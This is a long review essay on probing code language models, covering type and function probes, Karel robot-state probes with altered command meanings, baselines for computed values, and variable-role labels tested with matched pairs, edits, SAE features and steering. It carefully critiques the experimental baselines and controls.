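Gorgone and Carcassi report selectivity, but their control task gives each example a fresh random label. They consider this a reasonable approximation because names and values are random anyway. With these labels, the control always scores near chance, so selectivity roughly equals accuracy minus 50 points for the function task and minus 12.5 for the type tasks. The scores therefore don't measure how much a probe could memorise. Most of the protection against shortcuts comes from the design of the programs.

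These are the best scores for probes trained and tested on the same form of code:

| Model and code | Function | Argument type | Result type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, Java | 50 | 87 | 91 |
| CodeLlama, typed Python | 47 | 86 | 83 |
| CodeLlama, untyped Python | 12 | 84 | 44 |
| SantaCoder, Java | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SantaCoder, typed Python | 43 | 86 | 79 |
| SantaCoder, untyped Python | 4 | 85 | 40 |

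The 91 is above 87.5, the maximum if the control scored at chance, so either the control scored below chance or the figure is wrong. The probes read the argument type easily everywhere, with about 97% accuracy even in untyped Python. The other two tasks are much harder without annotations. The probes identify the right function almost perfectly in Java, but in untyped Python they are right only 62% of the time for CodeLlama and 54% for SantaCoder, compared with 50% for guessing.

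### Moving a probe to another language

Gorgone and Carcassi then tested each probe, without retraining, on the forms of code it had not seen:

| Trained on → tested on | Argument type, CodeLlama | Argument type, SantaCoder | Result type, CodeLlama | Result type, SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untyped Python → Java | 47 | 73 | 45 | 53 |
| Java → untyped Python | 73 | 64 | 4 | 15 |
| typed Python → Java | 61 | 48 | 84 | 77 |
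| typed Python → untyped Python | 82 | 73 | 20 | 17 |

The top row is the most informative about argument types. A probe trained on untyped Python can't have learned to look for type annotations such as `int`. When applied to Java, it still gets about 60% of argument types right for CodeLlama and 86% for SantaCoder, against 12.5% by guessing. The probe therefore can't depend entirely on Python's syntax, and the models must encode something about argument types in a partly similar way in both languages.

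What transfers between Python and Java could still be fairly shallow. Strings have quotation marks in both languages, and floats usually have a decimal point. A probe that detected only whether an argument was assigned a quoted value would transfer well without any representation of types as such. Lists are a better test because Java writes `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` where Python uses square brackets. In untyped code, the probes often recognised a list more reliably than the type of its elements.

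The bottom half of the table suggests that missing annotations, more than the change of language, explain why CodeLlama scores only 4 for result types when the probe is transferred from Java to untyped Python. A probe trained on typed Python scores 84 on Java but only 20 on untyped Python. In the Java programs, a declaration such as `int y` states the result type right beside the gap, and a probe can score well by reading it. In untyped Python, the model would have to work out the result type from the function's body. High result-type scores on annotated code are therefore poor evidence that the model infers what a function returns.

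A bug caused part of one difference between the two models. CodeLlama's software had split the fill-in-the-gap marker into four ordinary tokens, so the probes were reading activations from a model that had not received the instruction to fill the gap. The lower scores seemed to reflect how well CodeLlama represents types. Gorgone and Carcassi found the bug after reviewers raised tokenisation as a possible confound, and they reran the experiments. A random-label control would not have exposed it, because the control probe reads the same faulty activations and scores near chance with or without the bug. Checking that the model can fill simple gaps correctly would be a more direct safeguard.

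### Names that contradict the type

Random names stop a probe from learning that `count` usually means an integer, but they don't show what happens when a name suggests the wrong type. To test that, Gorgone and Carcassi renamed every variable after a type it doesn't have, so that an integer might be called `var_str`, and gave functions names that contradict their return types. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) had done something similar for English by replacing real words with invented ones that fit the grammar, though this only removes a cue without adding a false one.

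The probes were the ones trained on random names. Their argument-type scores changed as follows:

| Trained on → tested on | CodeLlama, random names | CodeLlama, misleading names | SantaCoder, random names | SantaCoder, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untyped Python → untyped Python | 84 | 61 | 85 | 76 |
| untyped Python → Java | 47 | 28 | 73 | 53 |
| Java → Java | 87 | 74 | 87 | 71 |
| Java → typed Python | 77 | 36 | 68 | 51 |

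All the scores remain well above chance, so the probes are not picking up only what the names suggest. The names in the probes' training data carried no type information, so the probes could not have learned the association themselves. The false cue that lowers the scores probably comes from the model, which learned during pretraining that names hint at types and mixes that hint into the same directions that the probe reads. Scores fell even in Java, where the true type appears next to the name.

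Some of the drop may occur because names like `var_str` differ in form from the random names in the training set, and a probe can lose accuracy on any unfamiliar input. Testing neutral names of the same form would help separate this effect from the effect of misleading meaning. Results on model outputs do suggest that misleading names have an effect of their own. In the code-search study that *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* cites, misleading names were often worse than random ones. In a case study in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed deliberately obscured code and kept names that were plausible but wrong.

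### Readable types and used types

Neither transfer nor misleading names can show that a model uses the type information a probe finds, because a network can keep a property in readable form without needing it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on one of these networks still distinguished past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, probes on the same design reached about 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

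*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by removing the property from its activations and measuring the effect on its predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on that property.

TypeProbe's results on untyped Python fit this pattern. The argument type should decide which function to call, but probes that read the type with about 97% accuracy can barely read the right function at the same position. The probes don't measure which function the model would have written, so their scores can't prove that it ignored the type. Gorgone and Carcassi make no causal claim and recommend interventions as the next step. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2025) had already restored correct type predictions on misleading inputs by changing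 the models' activations.

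## Probing for the values a program computes

A variable's type can often be inferred from nearby text, such as quotation marks or a declaration. But its value partway through a run may not appear anywhere in the text, and in general the only way to get it is to execute the program. If a probe can read such a value from a model's activations, that looks like good evidence that the model has executed part of the program.

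The activations also contain the program, which is a problem for probing. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at the last token of a standard transformer. This holds for randomly chosen weights and after training. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying each possible next token and keeping the one whose activation matches.

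Under the syntactic record hypothesis, a probe that seems to read a value has learned to compute it by executing the stored program. A small probe probably couldn't learn to execute arbitrary Python, but it might learn to execute ten commands in a toy language.

### A robot language with exact states

Jin and Rinard tested the hypothesis with Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. They kept five commands (`move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`) and left out loops and conditionals, so every command produces exactly one new state. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each one on five random 8×8 grids. Each training example contains the five grids before and after the run, followed by the program, but not the states in between.

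They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on these examples, only to predict the next token. Given five new pairs of grids, the model wrote a program that turned every input into its output 92.4% of the time.

As the model wrote each program, the researchers executed the commands and saved the model's activations, averaging them over the layers into one vector of 1,024 numbers. A probe used that vector to predict the direction the robot faces, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2 for a linear probe, 79.1 for a probe with one hidden layer, and 82.3 for one with two. These scores are for the "current" state, defined as the state after the command the model is about to write, so even this task requires some anticipation.

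The model can't have memorized all of these states, because the shortest training programs had six commands and no training example showed the grid after five or fewer. At those depths, the largest probe got the direction right 87% to 89% of the time. Its accuracy on position fell steadily from 93.3% after one command to 62.9% after eight, as expected if small errors in tracking the robot accumulate.

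None of this rules out the possibility that the probe itself has learned Karel. Early in training, the probes' scores were also sometimes high for a trivial reason. About a fifth of the way through, the model wrote nine `pickMarker` commands regardless of the grids it was given, so the robot never moved and the probe had almost nothing to learn.

### Changing what the commands mean

In their control, Jin and Rinard change only the meanings of the commands and keep the programs and saved activations. They run every program again from the same starting grid under the new meanings, then train a new probe on the old activations to predict the resulting states. If the activations held only a record of grids and commands, the new probe should do about as well as the original, because it would have the same record to work from.

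They tried two sets of new meanings:

| Command in the text | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | move | move | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn right | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put a marker | put a marker | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |

Suppose a robot facing north on an open grid runs the program `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. Under the original meanings, the robot ends one square north and one square east of its start, facing east. Under the flipped meanings, it ends one square north and one square west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings, it turns to face west, moves one square west, and turns again to face south.

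The random labels used to measure selectivity would not test the hypothesis, because no way of executing a program leads to a random label. Jin and Rinard therefore only reassign existing operations and do not change how programs combine them. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which probes coding agents for properties of programs, retrains its probes on shuffled labels. That check can expose a probe that fits noise, but a probe that computed the property from the text would pass it.

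These are the scores for the current state:

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse on the new meanings, so Jin and Rinard concluded that the activations hold more than a record of the program's text. Early in training, probes scored high with almost no gap between original and flipped meanings. This supports the design of the control, because a small gap is expected if the probe itself is interpreting the program.

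The gap for flipped meanings narrows from 5.9 points with the linear probe to 1.7 with the largest one, for at least two possible reasons. A larger probe is better at executing a stored record of the commands, whatever the commands mean. It is also better at working out the flipped state from the robot's true state, which is possible because the flipped path on an open grid is the mirror image of the real one. A narrow gap is therefore compatible with a model that tracks the robot and with one that mostly stores the text.

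This means the comparison can show whether the model represents anything about the robot's state, but not how much. Even a small gap is evidence against the hypothesis that there is only a record, if the gap is reliable and the comparison is fair. But the score of 82.3 doesn't measure how well the model tracks the robot, because the same probe scores 80.6 for a language the model has never seen.

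The comparison may also be unfair. The adversarial meanings make the robot's direction harder to track, since four of the five commands now turn it, compared with two originally. That alone could lower the score of a probe that executed a record. In a related experiment, most of the adversarial gap was in direction. For states two commands into a program, the linear probe lost 25.4 points on direction, 3.6 on position and 1.0 on obstacles.

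The flipped meanings have a different problem, which is that the output grids in the prompt show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. A probe for the original states can use this information, while a probe for the flipped states mostly can't. Jin and Rinard also ran the model with blank output grids, making it follow the original programs. For the state one command back, the largest probe then scored 82.5 on the original meanings and 82.4 on the flipped ones. They point out that such prompts are unlike anything in the training data and that flipped states are easy to derive from real ones. Still, removing the output grids would also produce nearly equal scores if they had been helping the original probe.

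### A fairer choice of new meanings

The same researchers took up the problem of fairness in a follow-up. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, state a condition that the new meanings must satisfy, and note that the baselines in a 2023 version of the Karel study do not satisfy it. Write acc(A, B) for the accuracy of a probe that predicts states under meanings B from the activations of a model trained on meanings A. Let R be the real meanings and N the new ones. The new meanings are a valid baseline if:

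acc(N, N) ≥ acc(R, R)

acc(R, N) ≥ acc(N, R)

The new meanings must be at least as easy to probe for as the real ones, both when the model was trained on the meanings being probed and when it was trained on the other set.

The quantity of interest is acc(R, R) − acc(N, R), which is how much a probe for the real states gains because the model was trained on programs with the real meanings. Measuring it directly would require training a second language model on N. The second inequality avoids the expense:

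acc(R, R) − acc(N, R) ≥ acc(R, R) − acc(R, N)

Computing the right-hand side requires only a second probe. If the right-hand side is positive, the left-hand side must be positive too, which means the model's training contributed to the score. The first inequality gives the same guarantee with the roles of R and N reversed.

To satisfy the condition, Jin and Rinard rotated the meanings of three instructions, so that `turnRight` turns left, `turnLeft` moves and `move` turns right. The language still has two turns and one move, so by symmetry neither version is harder. They also replaced the output grids in the test prompts with the starting grids, which removes the other source of unfairness. By the end of training, the gap was positive for all three probe sizes.

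They report results separately for states at depths where training programs could end, which the model had seen as outputs, and for states at other depths. The approximate figures are:

| Probe | Depths | Score on real meanings | Gap to new meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| one hidden layer | seen as outputs | 48 | 12 |
| two hidden layers | seen as outputs | 51 | 15 |
| one hidden layer | not seen as outputs | 52 | 4 |
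| two hidden layers | not seen as outputs | 58 | 7 |

The larger probe has the larger gap here, so the gap doesn't always narrow as probes grow. It probably narrowed in the first study largely because a large probe can easily turn real states into flipped ones. When the follow-up swapped only left and right, the gap was again close to zero, which Jin and Rinard attribute to the similarity between the two sets of labels.

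The table also shows that raw scores can be misleading. Both probes scored higher at the unseen depths, where the gap was much smaller. Someone comparing only raw scores would have concluded that the model represents those states better.

I give this version more weight than the original experiment, but it still tests only one small model trained on one toy language.

### Real Python and the values already in the prompt

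Equally symmetrical changes are hard to find for a general-purpose language. Swapping `+` and `-` in Python changes the size and sign of the results, and strings support only `+`. Thimmaiah and colleagues did swap operators, but instead of using probes, they gave a model the rules of the language in the prompt and asked it to write out every variable in scope after each step. Studies that probe for values in Python need some other baseline.

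*CodeRL+* (2025), which trains code models with feedback about execution, ran generated solutions to coding problems and recorded the final values of numeric variables. It fitted linear probes to predict those values from a model's activations, and interpreted a lower error as closer agreement between the activations and what the code does. This kind of result can be hard to interpret because each model was probed on code it had written itself, so one model could get a lower error by writing programs whose final values are easier to predict. A model might also get a lower error if its activations made the numbers in the text easier to decode.

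Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, dealt with this second problem on a simpler task. Their prompts pair eight names with eight actions drawn from a pool of 25, then ask for the action that belongs to one name. Guessing at random from the pool would be right 4% of the time, but a probe that only detected which actions are in the prompt could guess among those eight and be right 12.5% of the time. They judged their probes against that higher figure, 1/K, where K is the number of candidates in the prompt.

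A short program shows how much the choice of baseline matters when the answer is a value:

```
1  width = 4
2  depth = 7
3  spare = 2
4  width = depth
5  print(width)
```

Suppose the probe must predict the final value of `width`, which can be any digit from 0 to 9. Guessing among all ten digits succeeds 10% of the time. Only 4, 7 and 2 occur in the text, so guessing among those succeeds 33% of the time, 3.3 times the looser baseline, without executing anything. If line 4 were `width = depth + spare`, the answer would be 9, and guessing a digit from the text would always fail. When a share p of the answers appear among K values in the text, guessing among those values at random succeeds p/K of the time. Random guessing therefore can't beat the present-value baseline of 1/K on average, but a better shortcut, such as favouring the most recent number, could.

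In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) applied both baselines to real code. They executed standard solutions to two sets of Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval, recorded variables' final values, and probed four code models that predicted those values correctly 70% to 75% of the time. Probes for three of the four models were 28% to 37% accurate, or 2.8 to 3.7 times the 10% baseline, which exceeded the twofold threshold they had set in advance. The present-value baseline was about 31%, and every model's 95% confidence interval included it.

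The probes matched the executed value 25% of the time and the most recent value 12% of the time, a hint that they were detecting more than recency. To test whether the decoded value was useful to the model, Ravulapalli and Chadha compared supplying it with supplying a wrong one. In earlier runs on the task with names and actions, wrong content had lowered accuracy in all 18 cases, but with executed code it repaired some errors in every model. In the clearest case, the decoded value repaired 49% of errors and a wrong one repaired 33%, so much of the benefit can't have come from the probe finding the right value.

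Two other tests suggest that probes tend to find information stated in the prompt. In a task about objects moved between boxes, probes recovered an object's original location 54% to 87% of the time and its current location at most 29% of the time. On CRUXEval-O, where a model must predict a function's output, probes at the answer position recovered the function's input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance and its output at 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. *Legible Failures* similarly reports that probe accuracy on the model's errors dropped to near the present-set baseline when a later instruction overwrote an earlier pairing, as an assignment does in a program.

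These results are weak evidence that models lack the computed values. Ravulapalli and Chadha mainly probe cases the model gets wrong, so the activations might well hold the value when the model gets it right. The CRUXEval-O test had only 7 to 12 wrong answers per model, far below the 40 they had set in advance as the minimum. A linear probe can also fail on a model that handles variables well. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), the best linear probe recovered only 30.87% of variable values, although interventions showed that the model passed along the information it needed.

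One of Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests had a positive result. Six models had to track a variable's value through Python programs that did not state the answer. When a model got the value wrong, a probe recovered the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the 1/K baseline. But the probe never outperformed the model's own output scores, and in 29% to 41% of cases the value it recovered was the model's second choice.

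Such errors don't establish that the model knew the value and lost it before answering. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1 and the final activation stores Z exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe of the activation is right on every error, but the output scores still contain Z, because the score for answer 1 is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. A fair test would compare a decoder of the activations with a decoder of the full set of output scores. They ran this test on 193 errors by a small model on the name-and-action task and found no detectable advantage for the activations.

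They think a decisive experiment on computed values would need answers that don't appear in the prompt, enough errors to analyse, and a baseline that uses the model's output scores.

### When the model itself can use the answer

Another way to keep a probe from doing the work is to let the model's own layers do the reading. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, combined this with ordinary probing on 24,300 short Python programs, each with a single digit as its answer. One program from their set, shortened and with other names, updates two variables four times:

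```
def run(times, p, q):
    for _ in range(times):
        p, q = q, p + 1
    return p

result = run(4, 3, 4)
```

The pair (`p`, `q`) goes from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5), and finally (5, 6), so the answer is 5, a digit that does not appear in the program.

The prompt contains a program followed by a question about the value of `result`. At every layer, a linear probe predicts the answer from the activation at the last position. Chen and colleagues call the answer available from the first layer where the probe is correct. They also copy the same activation into a second run of the model, whose prompt contains only the question, and run the remaining layers. The question alone makes some digits more likely than others, especially 1, so they subtract the scores the model gives for that prompt without any copying. They call the answer ready at the first layer where this method and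 the probe are both correct.

Availability usually came well before readiness. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the paper's main model, the average gap was 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of model depth.

The start of that gap is less certain than the end. Averaged over the models, the answer to a loop program became available about 12% of the way through the network, which is very early for a model to have finished up to four successive updates. This may be partly because an answer counts as available at the first layer where the probe gets it right. A probe that guessed correctly one time in five, independently at each layer, would have a 67% chance of being right at least once within five layers. Neighbouring layers are not independent, and the average gap stayed at around ten layers when Chen and colleagues required two or three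 correct layers in a row. But some answers are more common than others, and a probe can learn those frequencies.

For some programs, the answer also appears in the program's text. One family passes a value along unchanged, and another chooses between branches such as `return 7` and `return 3`. On the branching programs, a probe that detected which digits are in the text could be right about half the time, long before the model had computed which branch runs. The researchers' checks show that their probes trained properly, but not whether the probes detect a computed answer or a digit copied from the program. The present-value baseline would help tell these apart.

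Readiness is harder to dismiss, because no one trained the remaining layers to decode copied activations. Chen and colleagues also copied activations into a different prompt and let the model choose from its whole vocabulary. Activations from before the point of readiness produced the right answer 3% to 18% of the time, depending on the type of program and the layer, compared with 20% to 44% for activations from that point. But the method can miss answers. The model answered correctly on some programs that never reached readiness. Among those in which the answer had been available, the copied activation from the last layer gave the right digit only 28.4% of the time. The model may have needed to look back at the code to answer these programs correctly.

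With both measurements, Chen and colleagues could separate failures that look the same in the output. When they increased the number of steps in arithmetic programs from two to four, the share of answers that became ready but came out wrong rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. When they nested function calls three deep instead of one, the share of answers that became ready fell from about 79% to 40%.

To test the first kind of failure, they took the activation from the layer where the answer had become ready and mixed it into the activation two layers later. This corrected 47.8% of the wrong answers on average. Some success was expected, because they had picked that layer for having a decodable right answer. The procedure also made 4% to 40% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the type of program.

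The clearest comparison uses pairs of programs that do the same computation, one with a loop and one with the repeated lines written out. The answer became available at about the same depth in both, but it became ready more often in the loop version. For programs with two interacting variables, the researchers copied the outputs of two late feed-forward layers from the loop run into the written-out run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's score but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong outputs. Copying the attention output from one of those layers corrected none. They tested this mechanism only in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In a separate analysis of late errors, the parts of the network responsible varied between model families.

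## Variable roles: one study from static labels to steering

Results from different interpretability tests are hard to compare when each test uses its own labels and models. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same labels for probes, controlled edits, SAE features and steering. The labels are variable roles, which describe how a variable's value changes as the program runs.

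The roles come from research on how people learn to program. Sajaniemi, in *An Introduction to the Roles of Variables*, defines a role by the succession of values a variable takes and by how new values relate to other variables. What the program later does with the value is irrelevant. Four of his eleven roles appear in this short program:

```
1   total = 0
2   best = 0
3   day = 0
4   while day < len(rain):
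5       amount = rain[day]
6       total = total + amount
7       if amount > best:
8           best = amount
9       day = day + 1
10  print(total, best)
```

| Variable | Values if `rain` is `[3, 8, 5]` | Role |
|---|---|---|
| `day` | 0, 1, 2, 3 | stepper: moves through a predictable series |
| `amount` | 3, 8, 5 | most-recent holder: keeps the latest value |
| `total` | 0, 3, 11, 16 | gatherer: accumulates individual values |
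| `best` | 0, 3, 8 | most-wanted holder: keeps the best value so far |

Lines 6 and 9 have the same form, a variable plus something else. `day` is a stepper because line 9 always adds 1, and `total` is a gatherer because line 6 adds data that nobody can predict from the code. Telling the two apart requires knowing where the added value comes from.

Roles are less definite than types. Sajaniemi and Navarro Prieto (2005), in *Roles of Variables in Experts' Programming Knowledge*, call them cognitive concepts and give the Fibonacci sequence as an example. A mathematician may see a variable that runs through the sequence as a stepper, while a beginner, surprised by each new number, may see it as a gatherer. They cite an experiment in which computing teachers assigned roles with 85% accuracy after a short tutorial. A variable can also change roles during a run, for instance if it stores a number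 that the user types and then counts down from it. A role label is therefore a fact about the program only under a written rule that settles such cases.

### Recognising a most-wanted holder

Vasson and colleagues wrote a rule for each role, and coding agents turned the rules into queries on a code property graph. *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs* (Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues, 2014) introduced this structure to search for security flaws. It merges a program's syntax tree, control-flow graph, and data and control dependences. Every statement is a node in all of these, so a query can start from a line's syntax and continue to the lines it depends on. Joern, the software that builds the graphs, uses one representation for all the languages it supports, according to its *Code Property Graph* documentation.

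In simplified form, the query labels `best` as follows:

1. It collects every assignment to `best`. Line 2 sets a starting value before the loop, and line 8 is inside the loop.
2. A control-dependence edge connects line 8 to the condition on line 7, so the replacement happens only when that condition is true.
3. The syntax tree shows that line 7 compares `best` with `amount` and that line 8 stores `amount`. The new value is therefore the one that has just won the comparison.
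4. No assignment is left unexplained, and `best` doesn't fit the rules for a stepper, walker, gatherer or follower. The query labels it a most-wanted holder.

The rule also accepts calls to `min` and `max`, and companion variables such as a `best_day` that changes under the same condition. None of this requires running the code, so the researchers could label 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Nearly three quarters of the labels are fixed values, variables that never change after they are set, and only 1,499 variables are most-wanted holders.

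### How far a human agreed with the labels

An annotator who couldn't see the automatic labels gave each of 660 variables one role or none. The table compares the two, with F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Role | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| most-wanted holder | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| gatherer | 0.900 | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| stepper | 0.957 | 0.579 | 0.721 |
| most-recent holder | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.549 |
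| all eleven roles together | 0.855 | 0.678 | 0.756 |

The rules miss a role more often than they assign one wrongly. They labelled 22 of the 38 steppers that the annotator found. For most-recent holders, the rules labelled 21 variables and the annotator labelled 30, but they agreed on only 14, so a high probe score for that role mostly shows that the probe has learned the rule.

These rates don't apply to the whole corpus, because the researchers oversampled rare roles and deliberately included variables that the rules had left unlabelled despite suggestive names such as `best`. They also didn't measure how often two annotators would agree. The taxonomy is open to interpretation, so some of the disagreement may not be due to extractor errors.

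### Matched pairs

The first test of the models uses 4,238 pairs of variables, in which one variable has a given role and the other is not labeled with it. Both variables come from the same programming language, are of the same kind (such as local variable or parameter), and are as similar as possible on the surface. The researchers inserted an extra mention of the variable after the relevant statement and recorded the activation at that mention, at four layers in each of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

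They compared four linear or single-feature predictors. One reads the residual stream itself. Another reads the SAE's reconstruction of it, which shows how much information the SAE loses. The last two read 64 SAE features or only one. The ranges below cover the five models, and the last column belongs to a later test:

| What the predictor reads | AUROC on matched pairs | Paired accuracy on role-removing edits |
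|---|---|---|
| residual stream | 0.906–0.913 | 0.813–0.877 |
| SAE reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 0.739–0.784 |
| 64 SAE features | 0.853–0.878 | 0.722–0.753 |
| one SAE feature | 0.722–0.782 | 0.622–0.713 |

The first column alone would suggest that all five models represent variable roles and that an SAE spreads each role over many features. The conclusion about SAEs is fairly well supported, since 64 features recover most of what a single feature misses. That conclusion also agrees with *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a broader comparison in which SAE features failed to represent complex concepts.

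As a baseline for the first conclusion, the researchers trained a classifier only on short character sequences from the code up to the probe's position. For most-wanted holders, it reached an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the residual-stream probe and 0.75 for the best single SAE feature. Average precision summarises precision across all cutoffs, and guessing would give 0.5 here. So for this role, a classifier can match most of the probe's performance using the text alone, without a language model. The probe beat the text baselines for every role and model, but sometimes only slightly.

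Averages also hide large differences between languages. The AUROC for steppers was 0.972 in Python and 0.682 in JavaScript.

### Neutral names

A probe could use a variable's name as a shortcut to its role, since `total` suggests a gatherer. To test this, the researchers gave neutral names to both variables in 100 pairs per role, without retraining the probes. The residual-stream AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. A classifier given only the names fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is chance level, so the renaming removed the cue.

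This rules out the variable's own name as the main source of the probe's success, but the edit leaves comments and all other names in place. If `best` becomes `v7` in a function called `find_largest`, the function's name still indicates the role. The test also removes a cue without adding a misleading one. The misleading names in Gorgone and Carcassi's type experiments hurt performance much more than this renaming did, although their task and models were different.

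With the cutoff fixed in advance, this small change in ranking still altered the probe's yes-or-no decision for 10.8% of the variables with the role and 12.4% of those without it.

### Edits that remove the role

A counterfactual edit compares the same variable before and after a change to its program, whereas a matched pair compares two different variables, usually in different programs. In the rainfall program, changing line 6 to `total = amount` turns `total` from a gatherer into a variable that keeps only the latest value, while its name, its starting value and the loop stay the same.

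The test contains 1,698 such pairs. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the original gets a higher score for the role than its edited version, with ties counting half. The residual-stream probes scored 0.813 to 0.877. A classifier that uses only the variable's name can only score 0.5, because the name is the same in both versions, and the classifier trained on code text scored 0.750. The probes are therefore more sensitive than the text classifier to the operation that defines the role.

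The SAE results look worse here than on matched pairs. Predictors that combine 64 features scored no better than the text classifier in most models, and reconstruction lowered scores by 4.0 to 12.3 points compared with the original activations. Some single features apparently detect a topic related to the role. In Gemma 3 4B, the feature chosen for one-way flags, which are two-valued variables that change at most once, is described as "boolean data types". It separates flags from other variables with an AUROC of 0.949, but its AUROC for separating originals from edited versions is 0.354, worse than guessing. That makes sense if the feature responds to true-or-false values, because a flag that can switch back is still a true-or-false variable.

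Whether this test can work depends on where the probe reads the activation. If an edit changes only what follows the variable's name, the activations at that name are identical in both versions and the probe scores them the same, which explains the near-chance scores there in the earlier comparison of reading positions. Probes at the end of the statement did much better on unmodified code, so the good results don't depend on the extra mention that the researchers inserted.

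### Good ranking, bad decisions

The same probes that ranked most pairs correctly still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. Ranking compares the two versions with each other, while a decision compares each version with a fixed cutoff. Four invented pairs show how the results can diverge when the cutoff is 0.50:

| Pair | Score of the original | Score after the edit |
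|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Every original outscores its own edited version, so paired accuracy is 100%. But three of the four edited versions still score above 0.50, so the false-positive rate is 75%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on originals and on edited versions, is (100% + 25%) / 2 = 62.5%. The real probes' balanced accuracy was 61.0% to 63.7%.

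The researchers had set the cutoffs on matched pairs, where the negative is a different variable. A likely explanation for the false positives is that the probe's score combines evidence from the defining operation with surrounding cues, such as a loop, a starting value of zero and a typical name. An ordinary negative lacks many of these cues as well as the operation, while an edited variable lacks only the operation, so its score falls but often stays above the cutoff.

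A different cutoff would help only partly, because scores vary from program to program for reasons unrelated to the role. Raising the cutoff to 0.65 in the example would reject two more edited versions but also the original in pair D. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found a similar problem with probes that judge medical answers. The probes ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, but for one model the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of writing.

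Paired accuracy is the better measure of whether activations respond to the defining operation. The false-positive rate matters more to someone who wants to know whether a given variable is a gatherer, because they have no second version of the program for comparison. By that measure, these probes are poor at detecting roles in code that resembles true examples of those roles.

### Who checked the edits

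Language models decided whether each edit removed the role. In the final round, GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed 333 unresolved cases and accepted 330 of them. It rejected one edit that had kept the role and two cases whose original label was wrong. The reviewers could see the proposed labels, which may have biased them toward agreeing. Nobody ran the programs or checked the verdicts by hand.

Language models do make mistakes of this kind. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) examined cases where a model disagreed with the benchmark about whether two programs behave the same. In 21 cases the model had overlooked a detail of execution, and in 11 it had relied on surface similarity, but in 17 the model was right. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that earlier studies found language models used as judges approximate human preferences on average but are sensitive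 to the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

Review errors are unlikely to explain the false positives, though. Suppose 10% of the accepted edits had kept the role, and the probe correctly detected it in 95% of them. Those cases would contribute 9.5 points to a measured false-positive rate of 70%. The rate on the genuine edits would then be (70 − 9.5) / 90, or about 67%. It would fall below half only if reviewers had been wrong about more than four in ten of the accepted edits.

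A more serious concern is that the edits came only from code patterns that the researchers' software could recognise and change, so the probes might do better or worse on subtler changes.

### Steering and removal

None of these tests shows that a model uses role information when it writes code. Vasson and colleagues tested this on short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, each with three tests that a correct solution must pass. They intervened on SAE features that had predicted roles well, in two ways:

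steering: new activation = old activation + strength × feature direction

removal: new weights = old weights − the part that writes along the feature direction

Steering applies at every token the model generates and is meant to introduce a role that the reference solution has but the model's usual solution lacks. Removal is meant to make an existing role disappear. It applies to every layer that writes to the residual stream, including while the model reads the prompt.

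Removal often did:

| Model | Role label disappeared | Role gone and tests passed | Tests passed before and after | Advantage over random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 | 1.3 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 | 1.4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 | 3.7 points |

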